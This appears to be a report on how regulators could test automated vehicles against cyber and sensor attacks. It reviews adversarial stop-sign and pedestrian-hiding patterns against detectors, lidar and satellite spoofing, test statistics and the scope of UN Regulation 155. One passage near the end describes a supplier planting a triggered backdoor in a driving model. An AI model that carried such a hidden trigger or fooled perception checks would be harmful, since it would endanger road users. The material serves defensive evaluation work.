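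Detection rates depend heavily on the attack. In ud din and Ahmed's lane-keeping simulation, the best monitor detected most of the altered data in the crude attacks, but its detection rate for the stealthy attack was barely distinguishable from its 1% false-alarm rate.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would be far too high in a car. Suppose a bus carries 2,000 messages a second and the detector judges each one separately. A rate of 1% produces 20 false alarms a second, and a rate of one in a million still produces one about every eight minutes. For one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving, the rate would have to be about one in 7 billion. Practical detectors therefore wait for several suspicious messages before they raise an alarm, which gives the attacker a little more time.

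Researchers often test detectors on public recordings of CAN traffic, and detection rates above 99% are common. These results may not hold for cars on the road. Many of the recorded attacks are floods or rapid injections that a simple message counter would catch. The recordings also tend to come from short drives in one or a few cars, so they include little of the normal variation caused by things like a failing sensor, a software update, a trailer or a very cold morning. A detector trained on one car's traffic may raise constant false alarms in another car with different options.

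The way researchers divide the data can also inflate the results. CAN messages a fraction of a second apart are often nearly identical, so if researchers assign them at random to training and testing, they test the detector on almost the same messages it was trained on. Using separate drives, or preferably separate cars, for training and testing is fairer. Some datasets also contain attacks that were added after the recording, so the false messages don't delay genuine ones or cause errors, and no ECU responds to them.

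A manufacturer that relies on intrusion detection should report false alarms per hour of driving, measured over long, attack-free drives in several cars. It should report detection separately for each kind of attack, including slow changes by an intruder who knows how the detector works, and state how long after the start of the attack each alarm came. An alarm two seconds after the first false steering command helps investigators and helps protect the rest of the fleet, but a car at 100 km/h has already travelled 56 metres by then.

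## How a vehicle's response to an attack is measured and tested

For most published attacks on automated driving, researchers report a success rate for one component, such as the share of camera frames in which a detector missed a sign. An approval authority needs to know how the attack changed the car's driving, which researchers seldom measure. Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers containing 63 evaluations of attacks and defences, of which only 16 (25.4%) covered the behaviour of the whole vehicle. For camera object detection, the component that researchers attack most, the share was 7.4%. In a comparable review of drone security, every attack paper tested the whole system.

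Cost is part of the reason. Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable research vehicle at about $250,000, and a successful attack may damage it.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

To make such tests cheaper, Shen and colleagues built a simulation platform called PASS and used it to test three well-known attacks that hide stop signs. They simulated 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The strongest attack made the detector miss the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but the car ran the sign only at 10 mph, the lowest speed tested, and never ran it under the other two attacks. The car had already detected the sign from farther away, and its tracking software kept the sign in memory long enough for the car to stop. At 10 mph, the car spent so long near the sign that the software eventually stopped tracking it.

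The altered signs in the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues failed for much the same reason. The car needs only one stretch of reliable detections before it must brake.

An attacker can design a sign to work over the stretch of road where detection errors can affect the car's response. Wang and colleagues defined this critical range as starting where the detector would first notice an unaltered sign and ending at the car's braking distance, because errors closer to the sign come too late to matter. They also corrected the mix of sign sizes used to develop the pattern, since earlier researchers had treated all sizes as equally common. A sign's height in the image, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/*s*². Halving the size therefore quadruples the number of frames.

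The table shows how often the simulated car crossed the stop line with the redesigned signs. Each rate comes from ten runs. With the original signs, all the rates were zero. Wang and colleagues left out speeds at which the car also ran the unaltered sign.

| Detector under attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 100% | left out | left out |
| YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | left out |
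| YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The signs' average success rates against the detectors did not predict how often the car would miss a stop. The redesigned sign for YOLO v3 defeated its detector 70.4% of the time and made the car miss every stop at 30 mph. The original sign for YOLO v2 had a slightly higher average, 71.2%, and never made the car miss a stop.

The result also depends on software other than the detector. In the main test, the original attack on YOLO v5 failed in all ten runs at 35 mph. It succeeded in half of the runs when the tracker dropped a sign after five missed frames in a row and the car braked at 3.4 m/s². A manufacturer that changes its tracker or braking limits should therefore repeat the test, even if the detector stays the same.

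Despite these stop-sign results, other attacks on detectors can be harmful. Wang and colleagues also simulated a T-shirt with a pattern that hides the pedestrian wearing it from the detector. The original pattern caused a collision in 47% of runs, and the redesigned one in 82%.

Tests on commercial cars show a similar gap for signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published hiding attacks on four car models from best-selling US brands. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, some attacks worked every time on a particular car, including one for which the original paper had reported a success rate below 20%. Testing a component from another system can therefore overstate or understate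 how well an attack works on a given car. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign, so the tests don't show how the cars would have driven.

Testers can work out in advance which component errors are likely to matter. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 121 papers and mapped the conditions under which an error passes from one part of the software to the next. For example, a false stationary car has to appear very close to make the vehicle brake hard, which is difficult to achieve against modern lidars. A false car farther away that seems to be moving into the vehicle's path can have the same effect, because the prediction software predicts a collision. The attacker has to keep up the deception over many scans, since prediction relies on a steady track. The map rests on expert judgement and can't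 replace testing, but it can help testers see that they should test moving false cars as well as stationary ones.

### What to measure

A full test needs several measures, because a car can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | Definition | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of approaches in which the attack reaches a stated goal | Counting camera frames instead of approaches |
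| Collisions and violations | Share of runs with a crash or a breach of traffic rules | Having no attack-free runs for comparison |
| Lateral deviation | Largest sideways distance from the intended path | Ignoring the width of the lane |
| Time to detection | Time from the start of the attack to the first alarm | Leaving out runs without an alarm |
| Time to a mitigated risk condition | Time from the start of the attack until the car is in a stable, stopped state | Rewarding the hardest braking |
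| False-alarm rate | Alarms per hour of attack-free driving | Quoting only the rate per check |
| Recovery | Time from the end of the attack until the car drives normally | Ending the test when the attack ends |
| Logging | Whether stored data let an investigator identify the attack | Checking only that a log exists |

Attack-free runs matter because cars and simulators also produce errors without an attack. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* reports simulated traffic with 76 kinds of V2X attack. There were 66 collisions without any attack and 66 with all the attacks combined, but the researchers could link seven of the latter to the attacks. They did so by tracing each false message to the command it produced and then to the vehicle's movement. Comparing only the totals would have suggested that the attacks had no effect. The high number of collisions without an attack also makes the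 simulation a poor guide to how often such attacks would cause crashes on a real road.

For continuous measures such as lateral deviation, the tester can subtract the attack-free result. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which tests driving models that reason in words, counts only the deviation beyond that of the normal run. An attack succeeds only if the average excess stays above a threshold for several steps in a row, so a brief jolt doesn't count, and a failure late in the drive isn't hidden by the average for the whole run.

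The acceptable deviation depends on the road. A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres of space on each side. In a 2.8-metre lane at roadworks, it has 0.5 metres.

Average time to detection can be misleading because it leaves out the attacks that the car never detects, which are the most dangerous. If a car detects an attack after half a second in six runs and misses it in the other four, the average is still half a second. A better measure is the share of attacks that the car detects before a deadline, which the tester can set from the distance to the hazard.

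Reaching a mitigated risk condition sooner isn't always better. From 100 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 4 seconds and 55 metres. At a gentler 2 m/s², it needs 14 seconds and 193 metres. The hard stop is right if the car can no longer detect the road, but it needlessly risks a rear-end collision if the alarm was false or another sensor still works.

Some attacks still affect a vehicle after the attack signal ends. In the satellite spoofing attack on Apollo, the position filter began rejecting correct lidar positions as outliers, so a tester should check that the car starts accepting correct data again. A fair test of logging would be to give an independent analyst unlabelled logs from attacks, ordinary faults and normal drives, and count how many the analyst identifies correctly.

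### When the attacker wants the car to stop

Stopping is usually the safe response when a car can't trust its sensors, but it may also be what the attacker wants. Shen and colleagues list this as a separate attack goal, "mobility degradation". Researchers have tried to cause it by making a car detect a stationary obstacle or a traffic light that stays red. The stuck car delays its passengers and may block the road.

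Sudden braking can be dangerous even if the car doesn't stop. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* describes simulations in which false shared data made a car in the next lane appear to be in the attacked car's path. The attacked car braked on 9 of 12 clear roads and on average lost 52% of its speed, or 11.7 km/h, within a second.

Common driving scores can fail to distinguish a stop from a crash. *AD²* uses a score that multiplies route completion by a penalty factor for collisions and other infractions. If a collision halves the score, a car that freezes halfway along the route without hitting anything gets 50%, and so does a car that completes the route but hits somebody.

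*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts blocked cars, collisions, departures from the road and wrong routes separately. It treats a frozen car as low-severity. That is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but much less so for a car on a motorway or a level crossing, or for a whole fleet.

A defence can also make it easier to force a car to stop. If a car stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker only has to make them disagree, which is simpler than creating a convincing false object. For example, the lane-marking check against satellite spoofing keeps the car in its lane but then stops it there. Testers should therefore try to trigger each defence.

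A stop should pass or fail based on where the car stops, how hard it brakes, and how long it stays there. A useful measure would be the ratio of the disruption's length to the attack's. If two seconds of laser light strand a taxi for half an hour until a technician arrives, the disruption lasts 900 times as long as the attack. If the taxi instead moves to the roadside and drives on a minute after the light goes out, the attacker causes much less disruption. The authority should also find out how many cars one attacker could stop at once.

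### How many runs are enough

Suppose a car fails with probability *p* in each test run and the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* runs without a failure is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

To claim with 95% confidence that a car's failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough failure-free runs that a car with failure rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. For a failure rate of 5%, that takes 59 runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. For a rate of 1%, it takes 299. If the car fails once during testing, the total rises to 93 runs for the 5% rate and 473 for the 1% rate.

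Published tests are usually much smaller. Each of the original stop-sign tests by Wang and colleagues had ten runs and no violations, which only supports a violation rate below 26%. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* reports that its defence detected the attack in all 22 simulated runs, which supports a miss rate below about 13%. That result is encouraging but far from proof of reliable detection.

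The 59-run test can also fail cars that meet the 5% limit. A car with a true failure rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of passing. If two laboratories test that car, there is a 42% chance that one will pass it and the other will fail it, even if neither makes a mistake. An authority should therefore ask for the number of failures and the range of failure rates consistent with that number, as well as the verdict.

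At ten minutes per run, 59 runs take about 10 hours and 299 runs take about 50 hours. Italy's two-day limit for repeating tests would be enough to check only one attack at the 5% level, or perhaps none if the equipment needs much adjustment.

The calculation is valid only for conditions like those in the test. Running the same deterministic simulation 59 times gives the same result each time, so it counts as one test. The tester therefore has to draw the speed, distance, weather and other conditions at random from the ranges the claim covers.

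Even then, the result is an average, and an attacker doesn't choose conditions at random. Suppose a car fails only in low sun, which occurs in 2% of the conditions. A set of 59 random runs has a 30% chance of not including low sun at all, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can wait for low sun and succeed every time. The satellite spoofing attack on Apollo similarly probes for moments when the position filter is vulnerable.

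Random runs can't rule out a successful attack by someone who adapts to the defence, however many runs are done. A tester can instead give a skilled team the design of the defence, suitable equipment and a fixed number of weeks to beat it. The time, skill and equipment the team needed would be direct evidence for the attack-feasibility rating in the manufacturer's risk assessment, though the test wouldn't produce a failure rate. Shen and colleagues found that only three of eight defence papers had tried any attack adapted to the defence.

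### What false alarms cost

A detector that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With an error rate of one in a million per check, it raises a false alarm about every 28 hours of operation. A private car driven for an hour a day would have about one false alarm a month, which may be tolerable.

A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 20 hours a day would have about 720 false alarms a day. If every alarm stopped a taxi in its lane, the defence would probably cause more disruption than attacks would. Limiting the whole fleet to one false alarm a day would require an error rate of about one in 720 million checks.

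Nearly all alarms will be false if attacks are rare. If each car meets one real attack in 100,000 hours of driving, this detector would raise about 3,600 false alarms for every real attack. The car therefore needs graded responses. It could slow slightly and check its other sensors after a first alarm, and stop only if the problem persists. This delays the response to a real attack, so the manufacturer should measure both the number of false stops avoided and the extra distance the car travels before it responds.

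To demonstrate even the one-in-a-million rate, the tester needs about 3 million checks without a false alarm, or 83 hours of driving, by the same reasoning as for test runs. Successive checks are often nearly identical, so more driving is needed in practice. This driving needs no attack equipment, and a manufacturer can collect the data on public roads while testing other functions.

### Simulation

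Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of attacks at dangerous speeds. A useful attack simulation is closed-loop, which means the car's actions change what its sensors measure next, unlike in a replay of a recorded drive.

The simulated attack has to resemble the real one. Shen and colleagues compared stop-sign detections in their simulator with 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75 (range 0.62 to 0.80). They consider this sufficient for research, but it is weaker support for an approval. Correlation shows that simulated and real detections rise and fall together, but a simulator that always overstated the detection rate by 20 percentage points could still correlate perfectly with real drives. The comparison also covered only one attack and did not include stopping positions.

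Small modelling choices can change the outcome. Wang and colleagues filmed real signs, calculated how often the detector missed them at each distance, and had the simulator drop detections at random at that rate, which treats the frames as independent. Under that assumption, a detector that finds a sign in 90.4% of frames has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing it six times in a row, so a tracker that drops a sign after six misses would almost never lose it. Real misses tend to come in clusters, so the true risk of losing the sign is higher, but the average rate alone is not enough to calculate how much higher.

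Simulated sensor attacks have the same weakness. Researchers often represent a lidar attack by the number of false points it can inject. Better optics raised that number more than sixfold for one lidar, so a simulation based on the lower number would have missed attacks that were physically possible.

To validate a simulation, a manufacturer could use it to predict the results of a few dozen track tests before running them, including some in which the simulated car only just stops in time. It should compare the simulated and measured results separately for the raw sensor data, the detected objects and the car's movement, because two errors can cancel each other out. The authority should agree on the acceptable differences with the manufacturer beforehand.

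Baldini adds that a simulation should include worn sensors and actuators. A new, clean camera may resist an attack that succeeds once the lens is scratched or dirty.

### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's real computers run in a laboratory while a simulator supplies the road and sensor data, so the brakes can fail without endangering anyone. The test shows whether the processor responds in time and how the control units react when a tester floods their network or sends false commands.

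What a test can show depends on where the tester inserts the false data. If false lidar points go straight into the driving computer, the test bypasses the lidar's optics and any defence inside it, such as pulse fingerprinting. That is fine for testing sensor fusion, but to test the lidar itself, the tester has to send it real light.

*MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that can run adversarial tests with software alone, with real hardware and with a real vehicle. It offers 23 digital attacks and 10 physical ones. If the result of an attack changes between these three stages, the change points to where the simulation is wrong. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware, citing the stop-sign results of Wang and colleagues.

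### Penetration testing and fuzzing

A functional test checks that a system does what it should. Baldini explains that a security test must also look for things the system should not do, such as leaking a cryptographic key through its power consumption. There is no limit to the number of such things, so testing cannot cover them all.

In a penetration test, skilled testers try to break in as an attacker would. They may work with no inside knowledge (black box) or with design documents (white box). White-box tests usually find more weaknesses in the same time and give better protection if secrets leak later. A successful break-in proves that a route exists, but one may also exist if the testers fail to find it in the time they have.

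Two penetration tests are hard to compare unless the testers agree on the scope. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends writing down the attacker's steps in advance and repeating them identically on every system. This would suit a basic test that all manufacturers have to pass. The testers would still need time to explore freely, since a real attacker won't be limited to those steps.

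Fuzzing sends large amounts of random or malformed input to a system to make it fail. It is good at finding crashes in software that reads messages or files, and testers can repeat it automatically after every update. It can't try every input, because eight bytes of CAN data have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and sending them all for one identifier at 4,000 messages a second would take about 146 million years. Fuzzers therefore need to select inputs based on the message format or the system's reactions.

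Testing also requires a definition of failure. A fuzzer that detects only software crashes will miss a message that releases the brakes while the control unit keeps running normally, so the tester should monitor the brakes and steering as well as the software.

### Track tests with attack equipment

Only a test with a real car, real sensors and a real attack signal includes everything from the optics to the tyres, but such tests are slow to run, expensive and limited to speeds at which a failure won't hurt anyone. In the lidar tests, for example, the self-driving vehicle hit the inflatable car at 5 km/h.

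Track tests are most useful to a certifier for checking the simulation and the few cases that matter most. Soft targets and a remote emergency stop allow tests at higher speeds. Tests with radio signals need a shielded site or special permission, and everyone near a laser test needs eye protection.

Public roads are unsuitable for testing attacks because other road users can't consent to the risk. Baldini notes that driving in traffic reveals situations nobody planned for, but that testers can't reproduce them.

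Different laboratories also have to get the same result when they test the same car. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) defines repeatability as the ability of different parties to obtain almost identical and accurate estimates under similar conditions. Low variation within one laboratory isn't enough, because a badly focused laser can be just as ineffective in every test.

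For ordinary safety tests, ISO (2025) specifies how to validate the movement of the carriers that pull car and pedestrian dummies across a track, so that different laboratories' tests are comparable. There seems to be no equivalent standard for attack equipment. Several laboratories could start by attacking the same reference sensor, measuring the signal that reaches it, and publishing how far their results differ.

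### Published or secret tests

Publishing a test lets manufacturers prepare for it and outsiders check whether it is fair, but manufacturers may then prepare only for that test. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European consumers, has met this problem in ordinary crash avoidance. According to *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, systems optimised for narrow test configurations may score well but perform worse after small, realistic changes. Euro NCAP's 2026 procedures include tests of robustness to such changes for the first time.

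The problem is worse for attacks on perception models. A manufacturer that knows exactly which sticker a test will use can add it to the training data and pass without making the model more resistant to other stickers. In *Homologation Tests Protocols & Strategy*, the French researchers Regnier, Piperno and colleagues include checks for this kind of AI overfitting in their proposed approval tests, alongside tests of repeatability and robustness.

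If a test is completely secret, manufacturers can't examine or challenge its results, and different authorities could apply very different standards without anyone noticing. Secrecy is also hard to maintain once dozens of laboratories have the test.

The authority should probably publish the attack classes, the signal strength, the range of conditions and the pass criteria, but choose the exact pattern, timing and starting distance shortly before the test. Afterwards, it would give the manufacturer the full data and retire that pattern. Baldini proposes a database of test scenarios with restricted access to sensitive ones, which could support this. Secrecy matters less for a laser that floods a lidar, because a manufacturer can use knowledge of the signal strength to pass only by improving the lidar or the car's response.

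### What came of the 2020 recommendations

Baldini's 2020 report recommended testing the AI in automated vehicles on tracks, in normal traffic and in simulation, as one of 14 recommendations on testing and certification. Later rules broadly do this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's requirements for fully automated vehicles, allows virtual tests alongside physical ones, and the new UN rules use all three environments. *Recent advancements in automated vehicle certification* names virtual testing, safety management systems and in-service monitoring as the three features that distinguish the newer frameworks from older vehicle regulations.

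In-service monitoring also partly meets Baldini's recommendation to collect data from the road and use it to update test scenarios, but this will help with attacks only if manufacturers recognise them and report them as attacks.

The recommendations on attacks have made less progress. Baldini called for a standard test bed for vehicle cybersecurity and for standardised tests of how AI handles adversarial input. Fernández Llorca (2024) was still calling for new testing methods and for protocols to assess the robustness of predictive systems.

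Two documents address the first of these. SAE International's *Cybersecurity Testing, Verification, and Validation Methods* (2025) is a 90-page information report, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and SAE are also preparing a technical report on cybersecurity verification and validation, TR 8477, which Wooderson listed in December 2025 as not yet at the formal draft stage. A technical report also gives only guidance, so TR 8477 won't set a pass mark.

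China's cybersecurity standard prescribes tests, but mainly for communications, software updates and data. No standard from 2025 or 2026 appears to specify a test that attacks a car's sensors or perception under fixed conditions and sets a pass mark for how the car drives. Until one does, each manufacturer and technical service has to design its own test, and their results will be hard to compare.

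## Which attacks approval should cover

Regulators have to decide whether cybersecurity approval should cover sensor attacks and altered road objects before they can prescribe tests for them. UN Regulation No. 155 leaves the question open, and the safety standards that could cover such attacks deal mainly with accidental causes.

### Whether a sticker is a cyber threat

Regulation No. 155 is meant to protect vehicles and their functions from cyber threats "to electrical or electronic components". The text in the Official Journal of the European Union defines "threat" broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person, but it doesn't define "cyber threat".

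On a narrow reading, the regulation excludes altered signs. A stop sign isn't a component of the car, and a sticker on the sign doesn't damage, access or reprogram anything in the car. Nearly all the mitigations in the threat list concern access, messages, keys and software, which also suggests that the drafters had conventional hacking in mind. A broader reading would need a limit, because few people would call it a cyber attack if someone put a realistic dummy in the road and the car braked for it.

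On a broad reading, the definition also protects the vehicle's functions, including sign recognition, which runs on an electronic component. The regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset, and a perception model that a printed pattern can fool has such a weakness. Every component works as designed during such an attack, as is also true of many conventional attacks. When malicious input causes a buffer overflow, for example, the processor still executes its instructions correctly.

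A footnote weakly supports the broad reading. It lists ISO/PAS 21448, the first version of the SOTIF standard, as one example of what approval staff should know, so the drafters apparently considered a system's limitations relevant to cybersecurity approval.

It is easier to argue that approval should cover a laser aimed at a lidar than a sticker, because the laser's light acts directly on an electronic component. The threat list includes the example of a magnet held to a gearbox sensor, and it is hard to accept that example but reject the laser. An authority could therefore reasonably insist today that manufacturers assess lidar spoofing.

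For altered signs, both readings are defensible, but the broad one fits the regulation's purpose better. The problem of the dummy can be solved fairly simply by asking whether the trick would also deceive a competent human driver. A realistic dummy would, but stickers that make software read a stop sign as a speed limit would not, so the stickers exploit a weakness specific to the machine. Projected figures are borderline because a convincing one might briefly fool a person too.

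The EU's AI Act already treats inputs designed to make a model err as a cybersecurity matter. Its article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requires high-risk systems to be protected against them. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, but future type-approval rules for AI safety components must take it into account. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU governments with the European Commission and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives August 2027 as the planned date for the Act's full implementation.

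Until then, other EU cybersecurity law is unlikely to fill a gap in Regulation No. 155. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most digital products but exempts vehicles because Regulation No. 155 covers them.

### How an attack falls between two teams

If cybersecurity approval excludes an altered sign, the obvious alternative, SOTIF, may not cover it either. Under the current SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a dirty sign, that expose a weakness in the system. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, and the foreseeable misuse it covers is mainly mistakes by the vehicle's users, not sabotage by a stranger.

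A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers AI in road vehicles, including errors in AI components that lead to unsafe behaviour. A manufacturer could use it to set robustness targets for a sign detector and to justify its choice of training data. But a detector that copes with rain, dirt and random noise may still fail against a pattern optimised to fool it.

A manufacturer could fail to test a crafted sticker even if each of its teams follows a defensible reading of its own standard. The SOTIF team might refer the sticker to the cybersecurity team because it is deliberate. The cybersecurity team might find that nobody has accessed the network or tampered with the camera, treat the error as a limitation of perception, and refer it back. The AI team might then test the detector on thousands of dirty and damaged signs, and the detector might pass without being tested on the sticker.

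The teams also judge risk differently. SOTIF engineers ask how often a triggering condition occurs in normal traffic, but that frequency is almost no help in judging the risk of an attack, because an attacker can create the condition deliberately. Suppose ordinary graffiti forms a pattern that fools the detector once in a billion approaches to a stop sign. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each pass 500 stop signs a day would meet such a pattern about once every five and a half years. If an attacker copies the pattern onto a sign that 200 taxis pass each day, the fleet will meet it 200 times a day.

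The safety case that UN Regulation No. 185 requires could close this gap, since it concerns how the car drives, whatever the cause of the error. ISO guidance on the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems also "outlines cybersecurity considerations", according to *Véhicules routiers*, an entry in the catalogue of Senegal's standards body (ASN), but that is not the same as testing against an attacker.

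An authority can check for the gap without waiting for new standards. Whenever the SOTIF analysis excludes a hazard because it is malicious, the assessor should look for a matching entry in the cybersecurity risk assessment, and vice versa. If there is none, the manufacturer has to name a team responsible for the hazard.

### Reasons to name sensor and physical attacks

The main argument for naming these attacks is that a driverless car has nobody on board to correct its errors. A manufacturer may be right that a particular car has other sensors and can stop safely, but other sensors can share the same blind spot, and a forced stop may be the attacker's goal. An authority needs evidence of how the car responds, which the threat list doesn't clearly require at present.

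Some of the attacks are also cheap, such as putting up a sticker or poster, which takes little equipment and no access to the car. One argument against covering cheap attacks is that they often fail. Most attempts to hide signs from commercial cars did, although false signs have worked much better. Results vary so much by car and by attack that an authority can't assume either outcome for a new model.

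Cars with the same software share the same weaknesses, so a defaced sign that fools one automated taxi may fool every taxi of that type that passes in similar light. If one human driver misreads the sign, the next will probably read it correctly. Physical attacks still have a much shorter reach than remote ones, because a sign affects only the cars that drive past it, while a flaw like the Jeep Cherokee's exposes a whole fleet at once. This supports giving remote intrusion a higher priority, but a manufacturer can assess both.

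### Reasons to leave them out

A rule can name a class of attack by its effect, such as hiding an obstacle, and let testers choose the examples. It doesn't need to list every pattern, beam or shape that might fool a car. Nobody could write such a list, and attackers adapt, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Computers on Wheels* (2022) points out. The threat list already includes open-ended entries, such as software bugs and malicious CAN messages, and nobody expects a manufacturer to test every possible bug.

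A second objection is that hardly anyone has carried out such attacks. McLachlan, Schafer and colleagues (2022) make this objection in the most detail in *Tempting the Fate of the furious*, although they focus mainly on remote hacking. They surveyed the literature and found no case of criminals remotely taking control of a moving car. They did find more ordinary abuse. For example, an Australian mechanic used a carmaker's app to stalk an ex-girlfriend, and a former employee disabled over 100 cars through an immobilisation service that a finance company had fitted.

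McLachlan and colleagues also show how fears of cyber attacks can become exaggerated. One academic paper cited a ransomware attack on cars in London as if it had happened, but they traced the story to newspaper articles describing an imagined future. Industry groups predicted that cyber attacks could cost carmakers $24 billion a year by 2023. Another estimate put the actual cost in 2018 at $15.78 million, about 1,500 times less. McLachlan and colleagues worry that regulators will respond to spectacular but unlikely events and neglect mundane ones, producing "security theatre" that increases trust in cars without making them more trustworthy.

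In 1824, the wrought-iron boilers of the steamboat *Aetna* exploded, killing thirteen people. The public concluded that copper boilers were safe even at high pressure, contrary to the emerging scientific view, and this seems to have delayed adoption of the safer technology. Regulators responding to a famous stop-sign experiment could make a similar mistake if they prescribed defences against one kind of sticker and ignored other attacks, such as false signs.

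The lack of recorded attacks should affect priorities, but it doesn't justify excluding only sensor attacks. Regulation No. 155 covers remote takeover in detail, although McLachlan and colleagues found no malicious case of that either. Driverless cars are also still rare, and an attack on perception may look like an ordinary error. The NIS Cooperation Group found no recorded attack on a car's onboard AI, but added that such an attack would be hard to prove. Preparing for rare events is defensible when they could cause severe harm, provided it doesn't displace work on the thefts through headlight wiring that are already happening.

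Authorities could decide which attacks deserve a test by considering whether an attack harms only automated vehicles, affects many of them or leaves no obvious trace. The case for testing is weaker for an attack that causes a single crash with no particular target, because approving cars against an elaborate attack achieves little if a crude one works as well. Someone who wants to hurt people at a junction can remove the stop sign or throw a stone from a bridge. A missing stop sign endangers everyone and is soon reported, whereas an infrared display that only cameras can see may go unnoticed for weeks.

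The last objection is that manufacturers will design their cars to pass the test. McLachlan and colleagues expect this under Regulation No. 155 in general. They predict expensive box-ticking, and note that authorities check the defences that manufacturers disclose, so a company can keep quiet about a weakness until it has a fix. They are largely right about the incentive, although the regulation allows testers to look beyond the risks rated high. They recommend more comprehensive testing by the authority. Keeping the exact test pattern secret would also help.

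### What European bodies have concluded

In their 2021 report for ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues treated physical attacks on perception as a cybersecurity matter. They gave paint on the road and stickers on a stop sign as typical examples. The report recommended that manufacturers validate the security of AI models and data throughout a vehicle's life, because new data and updates can change a model. It also recommended that automotive, machine-learning and cybersecurity experts design these systems together, which would help narrow the gap between teams.

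Dede and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence was limited to theory and controlled experiments, and their report isn't a policy position of the Commission. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment still considered policy constrained by the lack of clear technical requirements for assessing the security of AI components.

The EU-wide assessment of 30 January 2026 goes further. National experts identified 107 risks and scored each for impact and likelihood. The highest combination any risk received was "critical" impact with "medium" likelihood, and fourteen risks received it. One of them is that an attacker changes how an automated driving system behaves "through adversarial techniques". The evidence the NIS Cooperation Group cites includes stickers on road signs, projected pedestrians and the lidar road tests at 60 km/h.

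The chapter on sensing systems seems to contradict this, because it says that risks to sensors generally scored lower. Its two top risks don't involve false measurements. They concern intruders who use a sensor to reach other systems in the car, or use those systems to reach a sensor. Sensors scored lower mostly because the assessment places the software that fuses and interprets their data in a different group, and attributes the harm from spoofing to errors in that software. Both chapters cite the same lidar road tests. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't use the low scores for sensors as evidence that lidar spoofing is a minor risk.

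According to the assessment, existing protection of sensors is adequate if they are isolated from critical systems and can't influence the vehicle beyond their intended function. This condition makes sense for intrusion but not for spoofing, because a lidar is meant to influence how the car drives, and a spoofed lidar still passes on its data as intended. The assessment also relies on fallbacks designed under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, but a spoofed sensor may show no fault to trigger them.

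According to the NIS Cooperation Group, the threat list in Regulation No. 155 "explicitly includes" the manipulation and spoofing of sensor inputs. This overstates the text, which mentions a magnet and satellite messages but not lidar, radar or cameras. The group's assessment isn't binding, but it is still useful to an authority that favours the broad reading, because a manufacturer would find it awkward to argue against a position that EU governments have taken jointly.

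### Risks that vehicle tests can't cover

The assessment finds that type approval, if authorities apply it properly, addresses many but not all of the top risks. The clearest exception is an attack through a supplier that a hostile government can pressure. Such a supplier could build a hidden function into a car or component, or send malicious code in a normal software update. Because it already has legitimate access, it can bypass many of the controls that the regulation requires. Manufacturers verify the content of their own updates, so this check doesn't protect against a malicious manufacturer.

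Some manufacturers can control their vehicles remotely, although malicious use of this ability is so far hypothetical. In 2022, a tractor maker remotely disabled machines stolen during the war in Ukraine. In 2025, a European bus operator found an undisclosed function in its buses that would let the manufacturer stop them.

One of the top risks combines a hostile supplier with an attack on perception. A government could have a supplier train a driving model to behave normally except in a particular situation or after a particular command. If the trigger were an unusual mark on a sign, testers who didn't know the mark would be very unlikely to find it, even if they tried many signs. The NIS Cooperation Group therefore recommends reducing dependence on high-risk suppliers and, where necessary, excluding them from critical supply chains. That is a decision for governments, because a technical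 service can't judge a supplier's exposure to political pressure by testing a car.

Charging equipment is also largely outside vehicle approval. The assessment cites a study of 235 public fast chargers in four European countries, which found that only 12% used Transport Layer Security, a standard method of encrypting connections. EU cybersecurity law covers the companies that operate the chargers, but a car still needs its own protection against a compromised charger.

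### How the UN has changed the threat list

The UN's vehicle forum has had opportunities to extend the threat list to automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs records that in November 2022 France submitted a high-level review of whether Regulation No. 155 suits automated vehicles, as part of a wider screening of vehicle regulations. The screening's main recommendations, given in GlobalAutoRegs' *Report on the fitness of UN Regulations and UN Global Technical Regulations* (2023), include new vehicle subcategories and a test mode for automated vehicles, but none concerns cybersecurity.

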